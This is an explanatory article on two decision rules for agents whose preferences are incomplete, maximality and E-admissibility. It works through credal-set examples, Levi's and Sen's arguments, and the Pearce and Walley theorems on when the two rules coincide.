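# Maximality and E-admissibility: two rules for choosing when preferences are incomplete

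## Preferences that leave some options unranked

Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose among options, usually advises choosing the option with the highest expected utility. This assumes that the agent can rank its options from best to worst. Maximality and E-admissibility are rules for agents that cannot. Such an agent may have too little evidence to fix the probabilities, or it may never have managed to weigh its values against one another. For some pairs of its options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Maximality permits any option that no single alternative beats, while E-admissibility permits only options that are best on at least one way of settling what the agent has left open. The difference matters most when an agent makes a series of decisions, because a rule that looks harmless at each step may lead to a result that is worse, whatever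 happens, than another the agent could have had.

### Expected utility and completeness

Decision theorists describe an option by what it pays in each possible state of the world. The payments are in utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If option X pays X(s) in state s, and the agent gives s the probability p(s), then the expected utility of X is the probability-weighted sum over all states:

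E_p(X) = Σ p(s) · X(s)

A ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility calculates this number for every option and chooses one with the highest value.

The case for doing so rests on axioms about preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One item on the list is Ordering, the axiom that preference ranks all options completely and transitively. Transitivity means that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Completeness means that for any X and Y the agent prefers X, or prefers Y, or is indifferent between them. In symbols, with ≻ for preference and ∼ for indifference:

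(X ≻ Y) or (Y ≻ X) or (X ∼ Y)

So there is no room for a fourth case, in which the agent has considered both options and none of the three relations holds.

Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must have complete preferences in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference, which is concluding that two things are equally worth having, and indecision, which is reaching no such conclusion. Kaplan argues that completeness is sometimes a mistake, because complete preferences commit a person to an exact probability for every hypothesis, which claims more than poor evidence supports. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* cites the opposing view of Donald Regan, who argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never judge that none of the three relations holds,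 only that she is unsure which of them does. The dispute depends on whether there is always a fact about how two options compare, and Regan's view commits him to saying that there is, even for options nobody has ever managed to compare.

### Open beliefs and open values

Failures of completeness are easier to see when they come from beliefs. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers an agent who knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Among the bets on offer, one pays 4 only on tails, another pays 4 only on heads, and a hedged bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected utility if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the hedged bet if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads if it is above 2/3. The agent can't rule out any of these cases. It could pick a probability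 from the range and maximise expected utility, but then its choice would depend on an arbitrary number.

The natural probability to assign to heads on an untested coin is one half. But one half is also the right probability for a coin that has landed heads about fifty times in a hundred tosses, a problem the Encyclopedia credits to the philosopher James Joyce. If an agent assigns both coins the same probability, the difference in evidence doesn't affect the agent's bets. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows in how the probabilities change, since one more head barely shifts the probability for the tested coin but shifts the other a good deal. That is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might sensibly prefer to bet on the tested coin at the same odds.

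The alternative is to represent the agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that the agent has not ruled out, called the agent's credal set. For the coin above, it contains one function for each probability of heads from 0.28 to 0.70. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the whole committee represents the agent's state of mind. An option then has one expected utility for each function in the set, though some of these may be equal.

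A credal set could also represent a single exact probability that the agent has but cannot identify. Isaac Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) calls such an agent's probabilities "imprecise", and reserves "indeterminate" for an agent who knows her own mind and recognises more than one probability as permissible. The first agent ought to make all her choices fit some single probability, even if she never learns which, but the second has no such obligation. The credal sets that follow are indeterminate in this sense.

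Completeness can fail even when the agent knows all the relevant facts. Raleigh quotes a case from the philosopher Ruth Chang in which a person must choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details of each filled in so that neither seems better. The person may know the salaries and hours of both careers and still have no fixed rate for trading money against freedom to think, and more reflection may not supply one. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, points out that a utility can be imprecise because the agent lacks experience, which thinking harder cannot replace.

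An agent's unresolved values can be represented by a set of utility functions, called a utility set, which is the counterpart of the credal set. One function might assign 10 to the legal career and 8 to the philosophical one, and another might do the reverse. An agent can have unresolved beliefs and unresolved values at once. Levi proposes pairing every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function and calculating expected utilities for each pair, although he concedes that other theorists have raised serious objections to combining the two sets in this way. A simpler approach, common in the technical literature, is to hold utility fixed and let only probability vary.

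### Three acts and no ranking

An agent with a set of functions instead of a single function can still be sure of some preferences. It unanimously prefers X to Y when X has the higher expected utility on every member of the set. This relation is transitive, since if X beats Y and Y beats Z on every member, X beats Z on every member. No option is unanimously preferred to itself. The relation is not complete in general, but it becomes complete when the set has only one member, which gives ordinary expected utility theory.

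The standard small example comes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. It has two states and three acts: f yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, g yields the reverse, and h yields 0.4 in either state. The agent's credal set contains every probability of state 1 from 0.25 to 0.75.

Write p for the probability of state 1. The expected utility of f is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p, and that of g is 1 − p. The expected utility of h is 0.4 whatever p may be. Some sample members of the credal set:

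| Probability of state 1 | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Over the credal set, the expected utilities of f and g each range from 0.25 to 0.75, while that of h stays at 0.4. Act f beats g only when p is above 0.5, f beats h only when p is above 0.4, and g beats h only when p is below 0.6. All three thresholds lie strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, so in every pair each act does better than the other for some p in the set, and no act is unanimously preferred to any other.

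Two options can be ranked even when their ranges of expected utility overlap. Suppose a fourth act pays exactly 0.1 less than f in each state. Its expected utility runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which overlaps heavily with the range for f, but f is better by 0.1 on every member of the set. The options therefore have to be compared member by member. Troffaes does this by subtracting one option's payoffs from the other's, state by state, and checking whether the lowest expected utility of the difference is above zero.

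With more information, an agent can sometimes rank acts that were previously unranked. Schervish and colleagues consider the same acts with a credal set in which the probability of state 1 is strictly above 0.4 and at most 0.75. Act f now has higher expected utility than h under every probability in the set, so the agent prefers f to h. Act g remains unranked against both, because it ties with f at 0.5 and with h at 0.6, and both values are still inside the interval.

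### Unranked options and indifference

Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them, although in both cases the agent prefers neither and will take one if forced to choose. The usual way to tell the two apart is the small-improvement test, which philosophers trace to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and, before him, to a remark of Savage's. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, adding a penny to X should make the agent prefer it to Y, since X plus a penny is better than X, which is exactly as good as Y. If X and Y are unranked, X plus a penny may still be unranked against Y. In Chang's example, a slightly higher salary improves the legal career without making it better than the philosophical one.

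The same is true of f and g. If f pays 0.01 more in each state, its expected utility becomes p + 0.01, which is higher than that of g only when p is above 0.495, so the agent still has no preference between them. The bonus has to exceed 0.5, half the prize, before the improved act beats g on every member of the credal set. To beat h on every member, f needs a bonus above only 0.15.

Raleigh thinks philosophers have made too much of the small-improvement test. The test shows that the agent prefers neither X nor Y, prefers an improved X to X, and does not prefer the improved X to Y. To conclude that X and Y are unranked, one must also assume that whatever is better than X is better than anything the agent holds equal to X. Someone who assumes completeness instead can conclude from the same observations that the agent holds X and Y equal and that its preferences are not transitive. Raleigh also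 mentions experiments by Messerli and Reuter in which most subjects seemed to violate transitivity when faced with hard choices of this sort. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that, for a small improvement, the argument is valid if and only if the agent's preferences over the three options satisfy this transitivity condition.

The test is therefore a weaker proof that human preferences are incomplete than its reputation suggests. For an agent with a credal set, however, the missing assumption follows from the definitions. Indifference between X and Y here means that they have the same expected utility on every member of the set. If the improved X has higher expected utility than X on every member, it must also have higher expected utility than Y on every member, so the test does separate indifference from the lack of a ranking for any agent whose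 preferences come from a credal set in this way. Whether a given person's preferences do is a separate question, and Raleigh's objection still applies there.

### Menus, permission and plans

A menu is the set of options available at one choice. A choice function takes any menu and returns the options on it that a given rule permits. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, adds the condition that applying the function again to the options it returned should remove none of them. Expected utility maximisation gives a choice function that returns a single option, unless several tie for the highest expected utility.

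When a rule returns several options because they are tied, the agent has reason to be equally happy with any of them. That reading is too strong when the options are unranked. Bradley compares this case to a vegetarian striking every dish with meat in it off a restaurant's menu. The remaining dishes have all passed a test, but they need not be equally good. Likewise, a rule for incomplete preferences is best read as permitting an option when the option has no serious enough fault to be excluded. If the rule permits both f and g, the agent may take either and can let habit or some secondary consideration decide. The two rules can exclude different options. On the menu of f, g and h, maximality permits all three acts, while E-admissibility permits only f and g.

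Sometimes the agent can also choose a mixture, an option that picks among other options by a chance device with known odds. Its expected utility on each member of the set is the average of theirs, weighted by their chances of being picked. Tossing a fair coin between f and g has expected utility 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so the uncertainty about the states does not affect it. Under the Independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. The axiom does not settle whether a mixture is on the menu. Someone free to toss a coin and abide by the result may have that option, but someone who must name f, g or h on the spot does not.

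Choices may also come one after another. Suppose the agent can take h now or pass, and if it passes, it must then choose between f and g. In step-by-step choice, also called the extensive form, the agent first applies its rule to taking h or passing. If it passes, it applies the rule again to f and g alone. In plan choice, also called the normal form, it applies the rule once, at the start, to the three complete plans: take h, pass and then take f, or pass and then take g.

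## Maximality and E-admissibility defined

Both rules use the expected utility of each option on each member of the agent's set. They agree whenever there are only two options but can differ when there are three or more, and their defenders disagree about what a permissible choice must have in its favour.

### Optimal options and maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen separated two things that people can mean by "the best option". Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". An option is optimal if it is at least as good as everything on the menu, and maximal if nothing on the menu is better than it:

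Optimal: X ≽ Y for every Y on the menu

Maximal: Y ≻ X for no Y on the menu

Every optimal option is maximal, because if X is at least as good as Y, then Y cannot be better than X. When preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because if Y is not better than X, then X must be at least as good as Y. A menu can have several maximal options and no optimal one if preferences are incomplete.

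Levi traces the word "maximal" to Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), a book on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's rankings into one. Suppose one policy is better than another only when everyone thinks so. Most pairs of policies will then be unranked, and everyone will rarely rate the same policy at least as high as all the others. But some policies will still be maximal, meaning that there is no other policy that everyone thinks is better. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, credit the idea both to Sen and to an earlier example by Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting.

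Sen's illustration is Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to choose one over the other. If the ass is indifferent between the haystacks, both are optimal and there is no difficulty. If it cannot rank them, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because either haystack is better, yet an ass that waits for an optimal option will starve.

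Sen (1997) gives the general reason in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. An agent may have to choose even if it has not finished judging, which he calls decisional inescapability. It can still avoid choosing an option that is worse than another available one, and maximality requires only this. In *The importance of incompleteness* (2018), he explores the need to allow for incomplete preferences in choice theory, particularly in social choice.

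Buridan's ass is a good argument against insisting on an optimal option, but not for choosing maximality over E-admissibility. If the ass cannot rank the two haystacks because it has not settled how much size matters against freshness, the larger one is best on some weightings and the fresher one on others, so both rules allow it to eat from either. One would need a third haystack, middling in both size and freshness, to separate the rules.

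### Maximality for a set of probabilities

To apply Sen's definition to an agent with a credal set, read ≻ as unanimous preference. For a credal set P and a menu A:

X is maximal in A if and only if no Y in A has E_p(Y) > E_p(X) for every p in P.

A finite menu always has at least one maximal option. If it had none, every option would have another unanimously preferred to it, and an agent could keep moving to a better option forever. Since the menu is finite, the agent would eventually return to an option it had left. Unanimous preference is transitive, so that option would be unanimously preferred to itself, which is impossible.

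The statistician Peter Walley adopted the rule in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the book that many later writers on the subject start from. In Troffaes's presentation of Walley's account, an agent prefers Y to X if it would pay some positive amount to have Y instead of X. The upper limit on that amount is the lowest expected utility of Y − X over the credal set.

In the running example, swapping h for f gains the agent 0.6 in state 1 and loses it 0.4 in state 2, so the swap has an expected utility of p − 0.4. The lowest value is −0.15, at p = 0.25, so the agent will pay nothing for the swap and would have to be offered at least 0.15 to be sure of not losing by it in expectation. The reverse swap has an expected utility of 0.4 − p, with a lowest value of −0.35. The agent will pay for neither swap, which is what it means, on Walley's account, for f and h to be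 unranked.

Walley also adds a condition to exclude weakly dominated options. One option weakly dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. For example, f weakly dominates an act that pays 1 in state 1 and −0.1 in state 2. But if the credal set included the probability function that makes state 1 certain, the two acts would have the same expected payoff under that function, so f would not be unanimously preferred. The inferior act would then be maximal by the definition above, but Walley's condition excludes it. Troffaes gets the same result, on the menus he considers, by deleting every weakly dominated option before he applies any rule.

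E-admissibility needs the same extra condition, since the inferior act is also tied for best under the member that makes state 1 certain. The problem arises only when some member of the credal set gives a state zero probability. In the running example, every member gives both states a probability of at least 0.25, so a weakly dominating act always has the higher expected utility and the condition changes nothing. Huntley and Troffaes leave the condition out because they assume that all probabilities are positive.

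### Best on at least one member

Levi proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and developed it in his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The E stands for expectation. For a credal set P and a menu A:

X is E-admissible in A if and only if there is some p in P such that E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) for every Y in A.

A finite menu always has an E-admissible option too. For any p in the set, an option with the highest expected utility under p is E-admissible.

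Levi was not quite the first to use the idea. Troffaes also credits the statistician I. J. Good, and Schervish and colleagues find a precursor in Savage's 1954 book. Savage is an unexpected source because his own axioms require a complete ranking of options. But in one chapter he considers a group of people who must act together, and he dismisses one of their options as "superfluous". Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, take him to be endorsing a rule on which an option must be best for at least one probability in a set, with everyone sharing the same utilities. If they are right, Savage was applying E-admissibility to a group, though he would not have allowed a single person to hold a set of probabilities.

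Levi defends the rule by arguing that an agent in doubt about probabilities may calculate expected utilities with any probability function it has not ruled out. If an option comes out best on at least one of these calculations, considerations of expected utility give the agent no reason to reject it. If it comes out best on none, every calculation is a reason to choose something else. Levi describes his position as a relaxed form of Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility. He still requires every choice to maximise expected utility on some probability function the agent accepts, but it need not be the same function every time.

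For a while he was less strict, and in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* he allowed maximality in certain special cases. He later withdrew this, and credits the change to criticism from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. His settled view is that an agent may use further standards, such as security, to choose among the E-admissible options, but may never choose an option that is not E-admissible.

### The verdicts on f, g and h

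In the running example, the expected utilities are p for f, 1 − p for g and 0.4 for h. Act f is best when p is 0.5 or more, and act g is best when p is 0.5 or less, so both are E-admissible. The better of the two always has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so h is never best and is not E-admissible.

An act is maximal if no single alternative is unanimously preferred to it. In the example, no act is unanimously preferred to any other, so all three are maximal.

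| Act | Values of p at which it is best | E-admissible? | A single act better at every p? | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 to 0.75 | yes | none | yes |
| g | 0.25 to 0.5 | yes | none | yes |
| h | none | no | none | yes |

If we think of the credal set as a committee, h is nobody's first choice, yet no motion to replace it would pass unanimously. Members with p below 0.4 would vote against replacing it with f, and members with p above 0.6 would vote against replacing it with g.

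The same thing happens on a larger menu. The last section described three of the bets that Troffaes offers on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The whole menu has six:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Maximal? | E-admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no |
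| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | no | no |

The two rules disagree only about bet 5, a sure payment of 2.35, which is maximal but not E-admissible. It is maximal because no single bet is better at every probability in the range. Bet 3 comes closest, with an expected utility of 2 plus the probability of heads, but that is 2.28 when the probability is 0.28. Bet 5 is not E-admissible because at every probability in the range some other bet has an expected utility above 2.35. The highest expected utility available is lowest when the probability of heads is 0.4, where bets 2 and 3 tie at 2.4, so bet 5 falls short by 0.05. Bets 4 and 6 are neither maximal nor E-admissible, because throughout the range bet 5 is better than bet 4 and bet 1 is better than bet 6.

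### Why the rules agree on two options

The relation between the rules is easier to see if the definition of maximality is turned round. To say that no Y is better than X on every member is to say that, for each Y, there is some member on which X does at least as well:

Maximal: for every Y in A there is some p in P such that E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y)

E-admissible: there is some p in P such that, for every Y in A, E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y)

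The two definitions differ only in the order of "for every Y" and "there is some p". For a maximal option, the probability function p can be different for each rival Y, whereas for an E-admissible option the same p must work against every rival.

Two results follow quickly. The first is that every E-admissible option is maximal. Suppose X is E-admissible, and let q be a function in P on which X is best. No other option has higher expected utility than X on q, so no other option is better than X on every function in P. X is therefore maximal.

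The two rules agree on any menu of two options. Suppose X is maximal in a menu containing only X and Y. Then X is at least as good as Y on some q in P, since otherwise Y would be better than X on every member. As there are no other options, X is best on q and therefore E-admissible. The converse has already been proved.

This argument fails when there is a third option, because a probability function that gives X at least as much expected utility as Y may not give X at least as much as Z. Act h has at least as much expected utility as f exactly when p is 0.4 or less, and at least as much as g exactly when p is 0.6 or more. The credal set contains values in each range, so h is maximal, but no value is in both, so h is not E-admissible. E-admissibility therefore permits h when the only alternative is f, and when the only alternative is g, but not when both are available.

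This difference also affects computation. For a menu of n options, Troffaes's method for maximality takes n² − n comparisons, one for each ordered pair, or 30 for the six bets. E-admissibility takes only n searches, one for each option, but each search is a larger problem because it looks for a single probability function that satisfies all the inequalities at once. On a small menu the two take about the same amount of work, so convenience is little reason to prefer either rule.

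### Compromises between values

The definitions don't require the members of the set to be probability functions. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi applied his approach to agents whose values conflict, such as an office manager hiring for a job that needs two skills. One candidate is best at the first skill, another is best at the second, and a third falls between them on both. The manager knows exactly how good each candidate is at each skill but has not settled how much each skill matters.

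The running example fits a case like this. The candidates are f, g and h, and the manager's utility set contains two functions. One counts only the first skill and gives f a value of 1, g 0 and h 0.4. The other counts only the second skill and gives f a value of 0, g 1 and h 0.4. Nothing is uncertain, so there are no probabilities.

| Candidate | First skill only | Second skill only | Both skills equally |
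|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Candidate h is a compromise. It is better than g on the first skill and better than f on the second, so neither is unanimously preferred to it, and all three candidates are maximal. But h is not best on either skill, so it is not E-admissible. Weighing the skills together doesn't change this. If the first skill has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, f is worth w and g is worth 1 − w, exactly as with probabilities, so one of them is always worth at least 0.5, which is more than h is worth. Of the three candidates, h is second best on each skill and therefore also second worst, a phrase Levi (2009) used in the title of a chapter on such conflicts, *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*.

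Levi accepts a compromise candidate if it is best under some compromise between the manager's values. Suppose h scored 0.6 on each skill instead of 0.4. A manager who weighted the skills equally would value h at 0.6 and the other two candidates at 0.5, and so would rank h first. Equal weighting is permissible in Levi's theory because he requires sets of permissible functions to be convex, meaning that if two functions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. So h is E-admissible at 0.6, but not at 0.4, where it isn't best under any weighting.

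If the utility set contained only the two original functions, a candidate who scored 0.9 on both skills would be best on neither function. E-admissibility would then require the manager to reject that candidate for someone who scored 1 on one skill and 0 on the other, while maximality would permit choosing the all-rounder. It is hard to believe that a sensible manager must turn this person down, so whether E-admissibility is plausible for conflicting values depends a good deal on the utility set being convex.

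But convexity is disputed. Seidenfeld and colleagues define a more general rule, coherent choice. The agent has a set of pairs of a probability function and a utility function, and may choose any option that is best on at least one pair. The rule coincides with Levi's when the pairs are all the combinations of a convex credal set with a convex utility set, but it doesn't require the set to have that form. They want this freedom because an agent may be sure that two events are independent, meaning that the chance of both is the product of their separate chances, without knowing what those chances are. Suppose one probability function gives each event a chance of 0.2, and therefore both a chance of 0.04, while another gives each 0.8 and both 0.64. The average of the two functions gives each event 0.5 and both 0.34. Independence would require 0.25 for both, so the average contradicts something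 the agent is sure of.

This is a good reason to leave some averages out of a credal set, but not out of a utility set, since someone torn between two skills has not usually ruled out caring about both. A theorist could accept what Seidenfeld and colleagues claim about probabilities and still include the averages in the utility set, which would make the all-rounder E-admissible.

### Whether a permissible option must be best on something

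The dispute is then about options like h at 0.4, which no member of the set ranks first even when the set contains all the averages. Levi argues that maximality permits them only by ignoring information the agent has. He compares two decisions, each with the gambles G1 and G2 and the option R of refusing both. In both decisions, the agent's credal set contains every probability of hypothesis H1 from 0 to 1. Levi gives the payoffs in dollars and treats them as utilities.

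| Option | First decision, if H1 | First decision, if H2 | Second decision, if H1 | Second decision, if H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 55 | −45 | 45 | −55 |
| G2 | −45 | 55 | −55 | 45 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first decision, the expected utilities of G1 and G2 always add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5 and refusing is never best. In the second, they always add up to −10, and when the probability of H1 is close to one half, both are negative and refusing is best. So E-admissibility excludes R in the first decision and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both decisions, because every pair of options is unranked. Levi thinks it obvious that the decisions differ in a way that matters, and that a rule that treats them alike misses this difference.

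Levi also points out that an option is maximal exactly when it comes first in at least one complete ranking consistent with the agent's unanimous preferences. Maximality therefore ignores the numbers behind those preferences. The agent has no unanimous preferences among f, g and h, so any ranking is allowed, including one that puts h first. But no probability function produces that ranking, because h ranks above f only if p is below 0.4, and above g only if p is above 0.6. The agent may hold either opinion, but not both together.

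Maximality does depend to some extent on how much h pays. If h paid only 0.2, f would be better on every member, so h would no longer be maximal. But maximality gives the same verdict on h for every sure payment from 0.25 to 0.75, while E-admissibility changes its verdict at 0.5. When h pays less than 0.5, some other option has a higher expected payoff on every view the agent considers possible, though which option that is can depend on the view. Whatever p is, an agent that takes h falls short of the best expected payoff by at least 0.1 when h pays 0.4, and by at least 0.25 when h pays 0.25.

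A defender of maximality can grant all this and still deny that h is a mistake. Anyone who criticises the agent for taking h ought to be able to name the act it should have taken. That act can't be f or g, because for each of them, some of the probabilities the agent accepts make it worth only 0.25. The critic can say only that one of them would have been better, not which one, and the agent can't act on that because it has to choose a particular act. This reply extends Sen's argument about Buridan's ass, which was wrong to starve because it should have preferred each haystack to starving.

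Levi answers by considering an agent that has a single probability but cannot identify it. He argues that this agent should not choose h. If h is better than f, p must be below 0.4, and then g is worth more than 0.6. If h is better than g, p must be above 0.6, and then f is worth more than 0.6. The agent therefore knows that h is not best, even though it does not know which act is. Levi sees no reason to relax this verdict when the agent's probabilities are indeterminate, and he draws an analogy to belief. Nobody should judge a statement true after ruling it out as a possibility, and in the same way nobody should judge an option permissible if it is not best under any permissible set of expectations.

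The analogy is weaker than the argument that precedes it. Someone who judges a statement true is committed to its being true, but someone who takes h need not think that h is best. She may think only that it will do, since she prefers nothing else to it. Levi allows that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit an agent to thinking it better than the others, and that excluding R does not mean R is inferior to the gambles. On his view all three options are unranked. A defender of maximality will ask why an option that is not inferior to anything should be impermissible. Levi's only reply is that a permissible option must be best on some permissible view, which is the claim in dispute.

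The argument about the agent with an unidentified probability is harder to answer, but it too depends on a further assumption. Many people would think that such an agent could sensibly choose h for safety, since h is certain to be worth 0.4 while f might be worth as little as 0.25. A strict expected utility maximiser would disagree, because the average of the agent's guesses about p is itself a probability, and h is not best on that probability either. But when the probabilities are indeterminate, there is no true p for the agent to be wrong about, and perhaps no sensible way to average the members of the set. The case against h then has to rest on the principle that every choice must maximise expected utility on some permissible function, and an agent with incomplete preferences has already given up part of the theory that principle comes from.

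Much of h's appeal comes from its safety, and the two sides differ over when an agent may take safety into account. Levi allows it only for choosing among E-admissible options, and h is not one of them. Maximality permits h, so a cautious agent may choose it but doesn't have to. Levi notes that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin do require options like h, because they recommend whichever option has the highest minimum expected utility.

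The dispute also depends on which other options are available. If the agent can choose between f and g by tossing a fair coin, the toss is worth 0.5 on every member of the set. That is more than h is worth, so both rules exclude h.

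## When the two rules disagree

Act h is typical of the options on which the rules disagree. If the menu is finite and the credal set is closed and convex, they disagree only about options that some mixture of the alternatives beats under every probability function in the set, though no single alternative does.

### Mixtures that beat a compromise

Suppose the agent takes f with chance q and g otherwise. Its expected payoff is q in state 1 and 1 − q in state 2. When q is between 0.4 and 0.6, both payoffs are above 0.4, so the mixture beats h whatever the probability of state 1. If the agent's credal set runs from 0.25 to 0.75, any q between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the mixture a higher expected utility than h on every member, because the mixture is worth 0.75 − 0.5q when the probability is 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.5q when it is 0.75. Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, describes h as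 "never Bayes but never beaten", where "Bayes" means best on some probability in the set.

The same is true of the sure payment of 2.35 in Troffaes's coin example, which is maximal but not E-admissible. Troffaes compares it with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of bet 2 and an 80% chance of bet 3. The lottery's expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and he suggests that perhaps the sure payment should not count as optimal.

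Adding mixtures to a menu can exclude a maximal option but never an E-admissible one. Suppose X is best on some member of the set. On that member, a mixture is worth the weighted average of the options in it. None of those options is worth more than X, so the mixture isn't either.

### Pearce's theorem

The general result comes from game theory. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what players can infer about the outcome of a game from one another's rationality. A rational player should make only moves that are best on some belief about what the others will do. In an example of Seidenfeld's, the second player chooses L, M or R without knowing whether the first player will choose T or B:

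| Second player's move | Payoff if the first plays T | Payoff if the first plays B |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 8 |
| M | 4 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 |
| L with chance 0.25, M with chance 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

R resembles h. It is better than L if the first player plays T and better than M if the first player plays B, but the mixture is better than R in both cases. Pearce proved that when there are finitely many states and options, some mixture strictly dominates any option that is not best for any probability. This means that the mixture has a higher expected payoff in every state.

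The proof uses a contest between an agent and an opponent. Let X be the option that is never best. The agent picks a mixture, the opponent picks a probability function over the states, and the agent's score is the mixture's expected utility minus that of X. If the agent moves second, it can always get a positive score, because some option is better than X on whatever function the opponent has picked. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the agent can guarantee the same score by moving first. So some mixture scores above zero against every probability function, including those that make a single state certain. That mixture therefore has a higher expected utility than X in every state.

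This step goes from "for every probability function, there is an option that beats X" to "there is a mixture that beats X on every probability function". The definitions of the two rules differ in just this ordering, which is why mixtures can make the rules agree.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) contains a geometric proof, credited there to Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. Each option is plotted as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. Then f is at (1, 0), g is at (0, 1), and their mixtures fill the straight line between them. Act h, at (0.4, 0.4), is below this line, and the mixtures above and to the right of it dominate it. A sure payment of 0.6 is above the line, so no mixture dominates it. A second straight line can therefore be drawn through (0.6, 0.6) with all the mixtures on one side and every point that is better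 in both states on the other. One such line has a slope corresponding to a probability of 0.5 for each state, and the sure payment is best at that probability.

Seidenfeld and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many states and to infinite closed menus using a more general minimax theorem. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends Pearce's result to games with compact, possibly infinite, sets of strategies.

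### Walley's equivalence theorem

Pearce's theorem concerns options that are not best for any probability, but a credal set usually leaves out many probabilities. In the coin example, bet 6 pays 4.1 on heads and −0.3 on tails, and it is the best bet whenever the probability of heads is above 0.75. No mixture of the other bets dominates it, because none of them pays as much as 4.1 on heads. But the agent's probabilities of heads go no higher than 0.70, and bet 1 is better than bet 6 at all of them.

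Walley proved a version of the theorem for credal sets (Theorem 3.9.5 of his 1991 book). If the menu contains every mixture of its options, and the credal set is closed and convex, the two rules permit the same options. A closed set includes all its boundary points, as the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 does when it includes both end points. The idea behind Pearce's proof still works if the opponent in the contest may pick only from the credal set. Convexity allows the agent to move first without losing anything. Closure keeps the scores the agent can get by moving second from shrinking towards zero.

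Schervish and colleagues strengthened the theorem by showing that the mixture that beats an option can consist entirely of E-admissible options, so an agent that takes h when it could toss a coin passes over a lottery between two acts that both rules permit. They also showed that the theorem still holds when the credal set is open, meaning it includes none of its boundary points, as long as the menu consists of finitely many acts and their mixtures.

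*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) shows that a mixture is E-admissible exactly when all the acts in it tie for best on the same probability function in the set. Acts f and g tie for best at 0.5, so every mixture of them is permissible. In the coin example, bets 1 and 2 are both permissible, but they never tie for best, so no lottery between them is permissible. An even lottery between them is worth 2 at every probability of heads, while bet 3 is worth 2 plus that probability. Both rules therefore let the agent choose bet 1 or bet 2 outright, but not toss a coin to decide between them.

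### Credal sets with gaps

The theorem fails without convexity. Suppose an agent consults two experts, who put the probability of state 1 at 0.25 and 0.75, and its credal set contains only these two numbers. It can choose f, g, any mixture of the two, or an act k that pays 0.6 in both states.

| Probability of state 1 | f | g | Even mixture | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
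| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Act k is not best on either row, so it is not E-admissible. But no mixture beats it on both rows. The values of any mixture of f and g on the two rows add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 0.5. Including k in the mixture doesn't help, because the new mixture beats k only on rows where the mixture of f and g already did. Act k is therefore maximal, and the two rules disagree even though the agent can randomise freely.

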